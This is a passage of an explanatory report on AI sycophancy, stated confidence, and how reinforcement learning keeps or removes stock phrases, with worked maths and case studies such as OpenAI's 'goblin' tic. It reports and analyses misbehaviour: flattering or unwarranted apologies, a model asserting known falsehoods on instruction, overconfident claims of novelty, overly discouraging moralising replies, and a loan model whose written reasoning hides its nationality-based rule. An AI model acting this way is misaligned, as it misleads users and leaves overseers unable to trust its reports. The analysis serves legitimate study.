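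Fine-tuning can damage a model in many ways, so the researchers tested other explanations. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of conditions. The warm models gave shorter answers, but their error rates still rose by 7 points after adjusting for length. Four of the five warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the problem. The cold rewrites may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth, and instructing a model to be warm had smaller, less consistent effects than fine-tuning.

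This training used no ratings or reward model. The models learned only to imitate rewritten answers that were meant to be as accurate as the originals, although the team checked just 50 of them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human conversation is one source of the problem, because people who want to be kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting each other. A model that has learned to be kind and to soften the truth together may pick up both habits when developers train it on one.

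Cheng's readers weren't swayed by a warm tone, but training a model to be warm may still be unsafe. Tone and agreement can vary separately in the finished answers people read, but changing a model's tone can also change its tendency to agree, and vice versa.

### What current audits measure

Newer models may have improved. Wu and colleagues report an automated audit by Anthropic that scores sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, averaged 1.60 over about 4,000 investigations, compared with 1.77 for its predecessor, Opus 5. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, also from 2026, says sycophancy is "markedly improved" from Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic also found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its name for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

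As that side effect shows, a sycophancy score doesn't measure whether an assistant's reactions depend on the quality of the plan. An assistant that mildly disapproved of every plan would score well, but users would learn no more from its disapproval than from constant praise. To find out whether praise still tracks merit, an auditor has to compare the assistant's reactions to good and bad plans, not just measure the change in its average level of praise.

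In conversations with real users, sycophancy varies widely by subject. Willison (2026) quotes a study of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The assistant normally gets only one side of a quarrel between partners, and spiritual beliefs are hard to check. Users may also want support more than a verdict on these subjects.

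The overall 9% depends heavily on what people ask about. Anthropic sorted 37,657 guidance conversations into topics, and more than three quarters were about health, careers, relationships or money. If relationship questions became more common, the overall rate would rise even if Claude behaved as before. The classifier also combines four kinds of behaviour into one label, so the 9% doesn't show how often praise was out of proportion.

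### When an apology reports no error

In its audit, Anthropic also counts excessive contrition as sycophancy. An assistant that says "You're right, I apologise for the mistake" is claiming that the user's objection is correct and that its own earlier answer was wrong. A test should therefore challenge both right and wrong answers, and record whether each reply is more or less accurate than the answer that was challenged.

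Wu and colleagues describe SycEval, a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues that challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and counted changes towards the truth separately from changes towards falsehood. In 2026 Kim and colleagues scored ten models on how well they resisted a user who pushed back harder and harder in medical conversations, and their ranking differed from SycEval's. A model that stands firm in one kind of argument may give way in another, so "gives in easily" is a poor description unless it includes the subject and form of the challenge.

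Separating the two directions matters because most first answers from a good model are right. Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and the user disputes every answer. The assistant apologises and switches on 18 of its 20 wrong answers and 32 of its 80 right ones. Those rates are 90% and 40%, so R is 2.25, and an apology raises the chance that the first answer was wrong from 20% to 36%. The apology therefore carries some information, but 32 of the 50 apologies are for mistakes the assistant didn't make, and its score falls from 80 to 66.

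Real users are unlikely to dispute every answer. If they object mainly to wrong ones, an objection is some evidence of a mistake, even when they give no reason. An assistant that yields fairly often might then do well in ordinary use but badly in a test that challenges right and wrong answers alike. Test results therefore need to include how often the challenges were justified, though apologising to a user who is plainly mistaken is still a fault.

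Reversals are also an imperfect measure of apologies. An assistant can apologize without changing its answer, as in "Sorry for the confusion, but the answer is still 12", or change its answer without apologizing, as in "On reflection, it's 14". The apology in the first example is a courtesy, or perhaps an admission that the explanation was unclear. SycEval and the medical test track whether the answer changes, so they provide little evidence about the words that accompany it.

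The evidence on the phrase itself is mostly anecdotal. Wu and colleagues mention a signed report from May 2026 about Doubao, a Chinese assistant made by ByteDance. When a user incorrectly challenged an answer, the assistant changed it and ended with a casual apology. It apologized for an error it hadn't made and didn't mention its real error, which was changing the answer. A single case can't show how often this happens, and the report doesn't identify the model behind the app.

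### What "I'm confident" would have to predict

Stated confidence is easier to check than praise, because many answers are either right or wrong. Confidence statements are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Words such as "probably" have no exact number, but answers marked "I'm certain" should at least be right more often than answers marked "I think".

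A statement of confidence can fail the first test, matching the assistant's actual accuracy, and still pass the second, separating more reliable answers from less reliable ones. If an assistant is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 95% sure, and 40% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure, it is badly overconfident. A regular user could still learn to discount both figures and use them to decide which answers to check. The phrase stops being useful to that user only when the assistant is equally accurate with and without it.

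Pooling subjects can hide whether a marker works across them. In an invented example, the assistant says "I'm confident" mostly on history questions, which it usually gets right.

| Subject | Right, with "I'm confident" | Right, without it |
|---|---|---|
| History | 720 of 800 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Medicine | 120 of 200 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Both | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) |

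Within each subject, answers with the phrase are no better than answers without it, even though they lead by 18 points overall. Someone who asks only medical questions would learn nothing from the phrase, and might trust an answer too much because the phrase sounds like a judgment about that answer. A study that reported only the overall result in the bottom row would wrongly suggest that the phrase is useful to everyone.

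Training doesn't automatically keep confidence honest. A program that marks only the final answer gives "I'm certain it's 12" and "I think it's 12" the same score, and a human rater may prefer the first because it sounds more expert. The treatment of "I don't know" matters as well. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, guessing always has the higher expected score, however unsure the model is. If a wrong answer costs c points and p is the chance of being right, guessing pays when

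p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A four-point penalty raises that threshold to 80%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, gives an example of such a trade. On factual questions answered without looking anything up, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, as the name suggests, the extra answers were right about half of the time, and "I don't know" would have warned the user of that.

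The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 followed system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) that asked it to assert things it knew to be false more often than recent Claude models did. It did so when it judged the harm to be low. A plain statement normally implies that the speaker believes it, so these answers expressed confidence the model didn't have, even without the words "I'm confident". Users often can't see the system prompt, and would then have no way to tell these statements from ordinary ones.

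A model's confidence can also be reliable on one kind of question and unreliable on another. The system card for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes experts using the model for difficult scientific tasks. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours without it. But the model overestimated the originality of its minor variations on existing work, and the card calls it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". A scientist might therefore rely on it to search the literature and still have reason to doubt its claims that an idea is original.

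These three results concern abstentions, false assertions and judgments of novelty, so none of them directly tests how an assistant words its confidence. An assistant could do badly on all three and still be right more often when it says "I'm certain" than when it says "I think". Testing that would require counting right and wrong answers for each phrase, broken down by subject.

### The case for courtesy

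Some phrases that fail these tests were never meant as reports. "I'm sorry to hear that" doesn't admit fault, and few people who hear a lecturer say "good question" conclude that the other questions were worse. Like a colleague's greeting, such phrases can make people feel welcome, and people may miss them when they are gone. On this view, a compliment should be pleasant and reasonably rare, but it doesn't have to distinguish good questions from bad ones.

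Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone supports part of this defence. If a warm style doesn't change what people conclude about their own conduct, a friendly opening before an honest verdict probably does little harm. It gives less support to the idea that readers prefer warmth. People liked being told they were right, but a warm style had no significant overall effect on how they rated the quality of a reply, how far they trusted the model or whether they would return to it. Its only detectable effect was to reduce the advantage that approving replies had in moral trust, meaning trust in the model's integrity. With 804 participants, the study could have missed a small effect, and each participant read only one reply.

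Wu and colleagues cite further evidence against a general preference for warmth. In a 2025 study by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, readers preferred less human-like answers in many settings. Both studies varied the style of whole answers, so neither shows what people think of a single phrase like "great question". Preferences also depend on the situation, and someone who has just mentioned a bereavement may want a warm sentence that a programmer would skip.

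The defence fails when the reader takes a courtesy for a judgment. "What a thoughtful question" is unlikely to mislead anyone about much, but "that's a really strong business plan" can lead someone to spend their savings. The assistant may say both out of the same habit, and to everyone. It makes sense to judge a phrase by its accuracy when somebody might act on it. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers label empathy, politeness, praise and unsupported endorsement separately, and warn that a list of banned phrases can change an assistant's wording without changing its judgments. Banning "great question" would spare regular users a tiresome opening, but an assistant inclined to approve of bad business plans could do so just as easily without the phrase.

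## Why does reinforcement learning keep words that no longer earn anything?

Reinforcement learning steadily makes a phrase rarer only if answers without it score higher. If they score the same, the average update does not change how often the phrase appears. If they score slightly higher, a phrase that appears in nearly every answer can still take a very long time to fade. Both results follow from how training assigns credit to the words of an answer.

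### Every token gets the same credit

The average reward is the sum of π(y|x) · R(y) over all answers, where π is the policy, as before, and R(y) is the reward for answer y. Training needs the gradient of that sum, written ∇, which is the direction in which to change the model's weights to raise the average fastest. Since ∇π equals π · ∇log π, the gradient is itself an average over the model's own answers:

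∇(average reward) = average of R(y) · ∇log π(y|x)

Developers can therefore estimate it by sampling answers and scoring them. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so log π(y|x) is a sum with one term per token. The reward multiplies the whole sum, so every token's term gets the same weight.

In practice, developers first subtract a baseline b from the reward and call the difference, R(y) − b, the advantage. Subtracting b doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities add up to one, so the extra terms cancel, but it makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason, samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. If a checker gives one point for a right answer and five answers out of eight are right, the baseline is 0.625. Each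 right answer then has an advantage of +0.375, and each wrong one −0.625. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive GRPO from these steps. They point out that one good step in the middle of an answer brings credit to all of its tokens, including "irrelevant preamble and filler".

Sharing an answer's advantage across all its tokens causes less bias than it seems to. If answers that open with "great question" are right as often as the others, training makes the phrase more likely when the answer is right and less likely when it is wrong. Over many answers these changes cancel, but they still add noise. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits an answer's advantage into hypothetical contributions from each token. Each token's update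 contains its own contribution plus those of all the other tokens, and in a long answer the others' combined contribution varies far more than its own. This makes decisive steps hard to distinguish from filler during training.

Training makes a phrase more common if the model writes better answers after it. Suppose a model usually writes careful working after "let me work through this" and tends to guess otherwise. Careful working would earn just as much reward without the opening, but the model seldom writes it that way, so training makes the opening more common along with the working. A closing line such as "I hope this helps" can't benefit in this way when a program checks the answers, because it comes too late to affect whether the answer is right.

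### One phrase in three stages

Let p be the probability that an answer contains some optional phrase. Its logit, θ, is the logarithm of the odds, log[p / (1 − p)], and is the quantity that training adjusts. The average reward is p · r_with + (1 − p) · r_without, where the two r's are the average rewards of answers with and without the phrase. When θ changes slightly, p changes p(1 − p) times as much, so

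expected push on θ = p(1 − p) · (r_with − r_without)

At first, the phrase helps. The model succeeds in 60% of answers that contain it and 40% of those that don't. If p is 0.5, the push is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Answers with the phrase score 0.1 above average and answers without it score 0.1 below, so training makes the phrase more common. Let one unit of time be the amount of training in which a constant push of 1 would raise θ by 1. If the gap in success stayed at 0.2, the phrase would go from 50% to 90% of answers in about 66 units, and to 99% in about 541.

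In the second stage, the model has learned to succeed equally often with or without the phrase. The difference in reward is now zero, so the push is zero whatever p is, and a phrase that had reached 90% stays at 90%.

In the third stage, answers with the phrase score c lower, perhaps because a new reward model penalises it. The time it takes to fall to 50% is

(1/c) · [2θ₀ + e^θ₀ − e^(−θ₀)]

where θ₀ is the starting logit. The middle term, e^θ₀, is the starting odds, and it dominates once the phrase is common.

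| Share of answers at the start | Time to fall to 50% | With c = 0.2 | With c = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13/c | 66 | 664 |
| 99% | 108/c | 541 | 5,409 |
| 99.9% | 1,013/c | 5,064 | 50,641 |

Use of the phrase falls slowly from 99% because, as with raters' comparisons, answers without it are rare. If the phrase now does as much harm as it once did good, its use takes exactly as long to fall from 99% to 50% as it took to rise from 50% to 99%. Unlearning takes longer than learning if the phrase used to help a lot and now does only slight harm. With an original benefit of 0.2 and a later harm of 0.02, it takes ten times as long.

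This calculation assumes that the phrase has its own logit, which is the same for every prompt, and that the difference in reward is constant within each stage. It also assumes that every step follows the exact average gradient, with no penalty for leaving the reference model. Real models have no separate parameter for "great question". The same weights influence many wordings, so an update that improves something else can also make the phrase more or less likely.

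### What the reference model adds

The penalty that keeps a policy near its reference model changes the second stage the most. With the penalty included, the push becomes

p(1 − p) · [(r_with − r_without) − β(θ − θ_ref)]

where θ_ref is the phrase's logit in the reference model. If the two rewards are equal, only the penalty is left, and it pulls the phrase back to its old rate. Suppose the reference model used the phrase in half of its answers and the policy now uses it in 99%. The difference between the logits is about 4.6, so with β = 0.1 the penalty works like a cost of 0.46, which is more than twice the phrase's original benefit. With β = 0.001, it works like a cost of only 0.0046.

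The penalty can also keep a phrase in use. Suppose the reference model already used the phrase in 99% of answers, and it now lowers the reward by 0.02. The formula that multiplies the odds by exp(δ/β) gives the rate at which the policy will settle. With β = 0.1, that rate is 98.8%, and further training will not lower it. With β = 0.01, it is 93%, while with β = 0.001 the phrase would eventually almost disappear. The same applies to an assistant that learned its phrases from example answers, because its reference model already uses them. If developers then replace the reference with the latest policy between rounds, the penalty will also help preserve any phrase that has become common since the previous reference was set.

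*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two answers have equal rewards, the ideal policy keeps them in the same proportion as the reference model did, whatever the value of β. If the reference model wrote a solution with a stock opening three times as often as without it, and both versions earn the same reward, the ideal policy will too. Lowering β doesn't make the rarer version more common, and it magnifies the effect of any small difference in reward.

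*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason why a weak penalty reduces variety. A real model usually can't reproduce the ideal distribution exactly. When β is small, training favors a higher share of right answers over staying close to the reference, even if the model reaches that share by repeating a few safe answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely wrote, so that the ideal policy uses all good answers equally often. They report more varied output with no loss of quality. With equal use, a phrase that doesn't affect the score, such as "great question", would appear in 50% of answers, which is better than 99% but still far too often.

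### What noise and normalisation do

In practice, training estimates the gradient from small groups of answers. If each answer has a 99% chance of containing a phrase, all the answers in a group of eight will contain it 92% of the time. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so when every answer contains the phrase, their direct effects on its probability cancel out. Most of the other groups contain only one answer without the phrase, and that answer's reward depends mainly on whether it happened to be right.

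This variation easily hides a small drop in reward caused by a phrase. If the model gets half of its answers right, rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. Detecting a drop of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 would then take about 2,500 answers without the phrase. If only one answer in 100 omits it, the model would have to sample about 250,000 answers. Until then, chance can make the phrase more frequent as easily as the lower reward makes it less frequent.

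GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the resulting update equals that standard deviation times the difference between the average directions of the right and wrong answers. For a group of G answers with k right, the standard deviation is √[k(G − k)] / G, which is largest when half are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong. Using 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would have a standard deviation of zero, so the model would learn nothing from them.

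Normalisation can make an unwanted phrase disappear much faster. If the answers' scores differ only because of the phrase, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty c, and the push becomes −√[p(1 − p)] however small c is. With very large groups, the phrase would then fall from 99% to 50% in about 20 units of time. In groups of eight, the push at 99% is only about a quarter as strong, because most groups contain no answer without the phrase. When the answers also differ in correctness, that difference accounts for most of the standard deviation, and the phrase's penalty stays small relative to it.

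The same division magnifies meaningless differences. A reward model may give eight equally good answers slightly different scores, and normalisation makes those differences as large as any others. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in a normalised update grows as the true variation in reward shrinks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both quality and variety when a reward model supplied the scores. In the second stage, the average effect on the phrase's probability may therefore be zero while individual updates still raise or lower it quite a lot.

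### How one wording wins without being better

Random movement of this kind can eliminate a model's variety. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a tiny language model to find routes through a network of 100 points. Most pairs of points had several correct routes, and every correct route earned the same reward. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs and then kept losing variety until it gave only one route for each pair. Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, the model's choices among correct routes become less even with each training step. The penalty preserved more routes but lowered training accuracy.

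The training used no baseline, so it made every sampled correct answer more likely. GRPO would stop learning at 100% accuracy, because the advantages are all zero when every answer in a group is right. That would preserve the remaining variety, but it would also leave a useless phrase at whatever rate it had reached.

Even the average push can favour one of two equally good wordings. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, treat each complete outcome as an option with a logit of its own. The logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities then changes at the rate

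p₁ · a₁ − p₂ · a₂

where the p's are their probabilities and the a's their advantages. Suppose 45% of answers are right and contain a phrase, 30% are right and don't, and 25% are wrong. Both kinds of right answer have an advantage of 0.25, so the rate is 0.25 × (0.45 − 0.30), or about 0.04, in favour of the phrase. It gains ground just because it was already more common.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse onto a few outcomes inevitable and say that the ratio grows exponentially. That overstates the speed for equally rewarded answers, because the advantage of a right answer equals the share of wrong ones, so the gap widens more and more slowly as the model improves. The effect also disappears if using the phrase is a separate decision from getting the answer right, as in the single-logit calculation. Real models probably fall between these cases.

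Experiments with answer formats show how strongly one format can come to dominate. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematical text and collections of worked solutions, each with a recognisable format, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The models quickly switched to a single format, typically during their first pass through the questions. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some answers in other formats, with about the same accuracy.

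The format that took over was usually the most accurate one, but not always. One model began with 62% of its solutions in a format called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in another, TinyGSM, and soon wrote almost everything in TinyGSM. Another model, whose initial training text had twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, started with a similar mix, and TinyGSM was still more accurate. But OpenMathInstruct1 took over, and overall accuracy fell.

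Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on TinyGSM alone, whose solutions are short Python programs with a note at the top. At first the notes used a mixture of single and double quotation marks, but the model settled on one kind during training. Python accepts either, so the choice itself can't have made the programs more correct. The model could have drifted toward one kind by chance, or it could have written slightly better programs after that kind. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but under either one, training can make a model settle on a detail of form that no reward was meant to encourage.

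*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a standard test after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's improvement disappeared on a newer test. One explanation is that Qwen had seen the older test during its initial training. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

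Another explanation is clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token can rise from 50% to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes both the argument that clipping helps wording that is already likely, even if the rewards are random, and experiments that cast doubt on it. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because one group has calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to matter.

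Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that the starting model matters too. They took two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 0.6. Most of the later version's gain came from one run that went from 13.5% to 80%, while the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. These experiments measured accuracy rather than wording, but they are a reason not to assume that a phrase was rewarded just because it became common during a single training run.

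### Vestigial reasoning

Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, applies a similar argument to chains of thought. He compares reinforcement learning to evolution, which can leave an animal with organs it no longer needs. Training reinforces reasoning that tends to come before right answers. Later, the model may learn to reach the same answers without writing out the reasoning. The text then no longer affects the reward, but nothing removes it. He calls what is left "vestigial reasoning" and suggests asking why such text was once associated with high reward, instead of assuming it helps now.

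His main example is an experiment on loan applications by Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model, with GRPO to approve or reject invented applicants. The model saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, job, income and expenses, but the correct decision was always to approve Canadians and reject Americans, whatever the other details. After about 150 training steps, the model followed this rule for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants.

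Nationality never appeared as a justification in the model's reasoning. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of answers, barely more than the 42.8% before training, and usually just in a summary of the application. In one pair of applications, a 65-year-old administrator earned $63,265 and spent $64,355. The model approved the loan when the applicant was Canadian, on the grounds that the shortfall was too small to be a major concern, but rejected it when the applicant was American, treating the same shortfall as a serious risk.

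Biddulph predicted that the trained model would give similar answers without its reasoning, and Arditi tested this by forcing it to start with the recommendation. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 73.6% with the original instructions, and to 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial, because the model can usually answer correctly without it.

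That conclusion is too strong. If half of the applicants were Canadian, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model therefore kept between about half and two thirds of its lead over guessing and lost the rest. Biddulph attributes the loss to the unfamiliar situation, since the model had always written its reasoning first during training. He may be right, but the loss could also mean that the model uses the text.

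An earlier test by Arditi and colleagues suggests that a model's written reasoning does influence its recommendation. They took 1,200 answers whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. When the reasoning and the nationality favored different recommendations, the model's recommendation usually matched the reasoning.

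Several commenters argued over what this means. One pointed out that the reasoning often ends by saying whether the applicant is likely to repay, so the recommendation merely repeats a verdict already written. Another suggested that the model first decides based on the nationality, writes an excuse, and then reads the decision back from the excuse because that is easier than finding one word in the application. He expected longer or more varied training to weaken this habit, and objected that swapped applications are unlike anything the model had trained on. Arditi agreed with much of this and called the reasoning a "reliable cache". In further tests, 75% of the recommendations stayed the same when the model could add to the old reasoning, compared with about 37% when it had to rewrite the second half.

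Unfamiliar conditions therefore weaken the evidence on both sides. Biddulph uses them to explain why accuracy fell without the reasoning, and the commenter uses them to explain why the model followed reasoning that no longer fitted the application. Together, the tests suggest that nationality affects the recommendation both directly and through the reasoning, so the model still uses the text even though some of it is redundant.

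The loan experiment is also an awkward example of words losing their purpose, because ordinary remarks about income and job security never helped the model discover a rule about nationality. The model wrote them because it was a chat model and the instructions asked for an analysis. Part of the reward was for format, including a marked section for reasoning, so training encouraged the model to keep writing something there. What it wrote there could be irrelevant, so the case is closer to the second stage of the calculation than to a complete loss of reward.

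Another result from the same study supports the mechanism more directly. Arditi and colleagues repeated the training with other rules, some sensible and some perverse, such as approving only people who spend more than they earn. For each rule, they measured whether the untrained model was right more often when it openly used the relevant fact. Training tended to make the model mention the fact more if using it had gone with more right answers, and less if it had gone with more wrong ones, as p(1 − p) · (r_with − r_without) predicts. The model's silence about nationality also fits, since training can't reinforce a reason that the model never gives. But the changes were small, and the researchers call this part preliminary because another language model had to judge whether each answer used the fact.

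### Would charging for length remove the waste?

The first commenter on Biddulph's post doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive ordinary training with a length penalty, which subtracts reward for each extra word or token. He suspected that the known examples came from unusual inputs, or from training that rewarded more than the final answer. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably fix the problem, as he had said in a footnote, but questioned whether all the examples involved unusual inputs. He also advised against the penalty because it could teach a model to compress its reasoning into text that people can't follow. He added that useless reasoning might even have some value, like a fossil, as a record of what the model once considered.

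A second commenter asked about problems that are too hard to solve without writing anything, such as a 20-line proof. Biddulph expected some waste there too. A model might learn to do five lines' worth of work at a time and still write out all 20.

A length penalty moves a phrase from the second stage to the third by making it reduce the reward, sometimes only slightly. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) tested a penalty of 0.000025 points per character on programming problems, where a correct program received about one point. That penalty takes off 0.0005 points for a 20-character phrase. Under plain gradient ascent, such a phrase would take about 216,000 units of time to fall from 99% of answers to 50%, which is 400 times as long as it took to rise when it was worth 0.2. Normalised advantages would shorten this time, and a long useless passage would be penalised more than a short phrase.

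Parekh and Goyal tested whether the penalty removes the right words. They cut off a model's reasoning at successive points and asked for an answer each time. They counted any reasoning after the model could give the correct answer as "theater". They then trained a detector to recognise theater from the model's internal activity, and applied it to reasoning on 131 test problems. The penalty shortened the average text from 12,382 characters to 11,349, but the share of texts the detector flagged rose from 26.7% to 37.4%.

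The penalty may have cut useful reasoning and left the padding, but the increase could also be chance, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (20% to 35% without the penalty, 30% to 46% with it). Accuracy was about the same, at 21.4% without the penalty and 22.9% with it. The experiment does show that shorter text isn't necessarily less padded, though it tested only one strength of penalty, and a stronger one might have worked differently.

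Their own method gives no reward to answers that the detector considers mostly padding. It reduced the flagged share to 7.6%, but accuracy in the same final test was 18.3%, which is about four fewer correct programs on 131 problems than ordinary training produced.

A penalty can also target individual reasoning steps. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step raises the model's probability of the correct answer and penalizes the least useful steps most. It reports 64.3% shorter reasoning on average and a 5.7% improvement in accuracy over the original model. This method penalizes a phrase that adds nothing to the answer more than an equal penalty on every character would.

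Other researchers are trying to replace the shared advantage. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the reward model to estimate how much changing each token would affect the score, and weight the updates accordingly. Their method beat GRPO in all four of their tests. The effect on stock phrases would depend on the reward model, because one that scores "great question" highly would give those tokens extra credit.

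Some of these methods could make a phrase harder to remove. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes work that updates only the minority of tokens where the model is least certain, with no loss of performance. If a phrase appears in 99% of answers, the model predicts it with very high certainty. Such training would mostly skip the place where the phrase usually appears, even in the rare answers that omit it and could show that nothing is lost.

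## Do the habits persist after the reward is removed, and what removes them?

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't look especially alarming at the time. The public record of what OpenAI did next is probably the most detailed there is of a company trying to get rid of a tic.

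### How the goblins multiplied

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in mentions of goblins a few months later, and this time OpenAI could see where the mentions were concentrated. Users could give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt describing a "playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as the average response without that personality.

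OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, but OpenAI doesn't say by how much. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the words, because answers that contain them are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI doesn't report scoring the same answers with the words deleted.

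The reward applied only to answers with the Nerdy prompt, but when OpenAI tracked answers with and without the prompt over training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if the Nerdy rate tripled from 1% to 3%, the ordinary rate might have gone from 0.01% to 0.03%. Training would produce this pattern if it raised the logit for goblin mentions equally with and without the prompt, since adding the same amount to a rare phrase's logit multiplies its rate by about the same factor whatever the starting rate. Nerdy answers' share of all goblin mentions would hardly change, so someone looking at a chart of that share could conclude that the habit wasn't spreading beyond Nerdy answers, even as it grew everywhere.

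OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so later rollouts mentioned them more often. Developers then reused rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which taught the next model to mention goblins by imitation. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

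In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had without it. Employees noticed the problem as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction against it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of six named creatures and all others "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

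### Why GPT-5.5 doesn't settle the question

The rise in GPT-5.5 is good evidence that one model can pass a tic to the next, but very weak evidence about whether a tic persists after its reward is removed. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may have been active for part of that training. The fine-tuning data also contained the words, so the model could have learned them afresh without any reward. And OpenAI reports no second training run that kept the old reward for comparison.

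OpenAI attributes the fall in GPT-5.4's goblin mentions after mid-March to the retirement of the Nerdy personality, which stopped users from triggering the habit, so this isn't extinction either. If Nerdy answers contained two thirds of the goblin mentions, removing those answers would cut the total by about two thirds without the model learning anything.

Later models could have provided a better test, but no goblin rate appears to have been published for any of them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists "collaboration style" among the improvements in those models, which came out in September 2026. Wu and colleagues describe a note from the same month in which OpenAI used side-by-side examples to show less stock terminology and awkward phrasing. They treat the examples as statements of OpenAI's aims, since selected examples don't give a rate. Even a count of zero goblins would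 leave the cause unclear, because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together.

Newer models have also developed different habits. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI warns in its guide to that model, released in November 2026, that final answers after long tasks can contain abbreviations and jargon left over from the model's reasoning or from other agents. This shorthand may be useful during the task, but a reader who hasn't followed the work can't decode it. OpenAI again suggests fixing this with an instruction, this time to write an answer that stands on its own.

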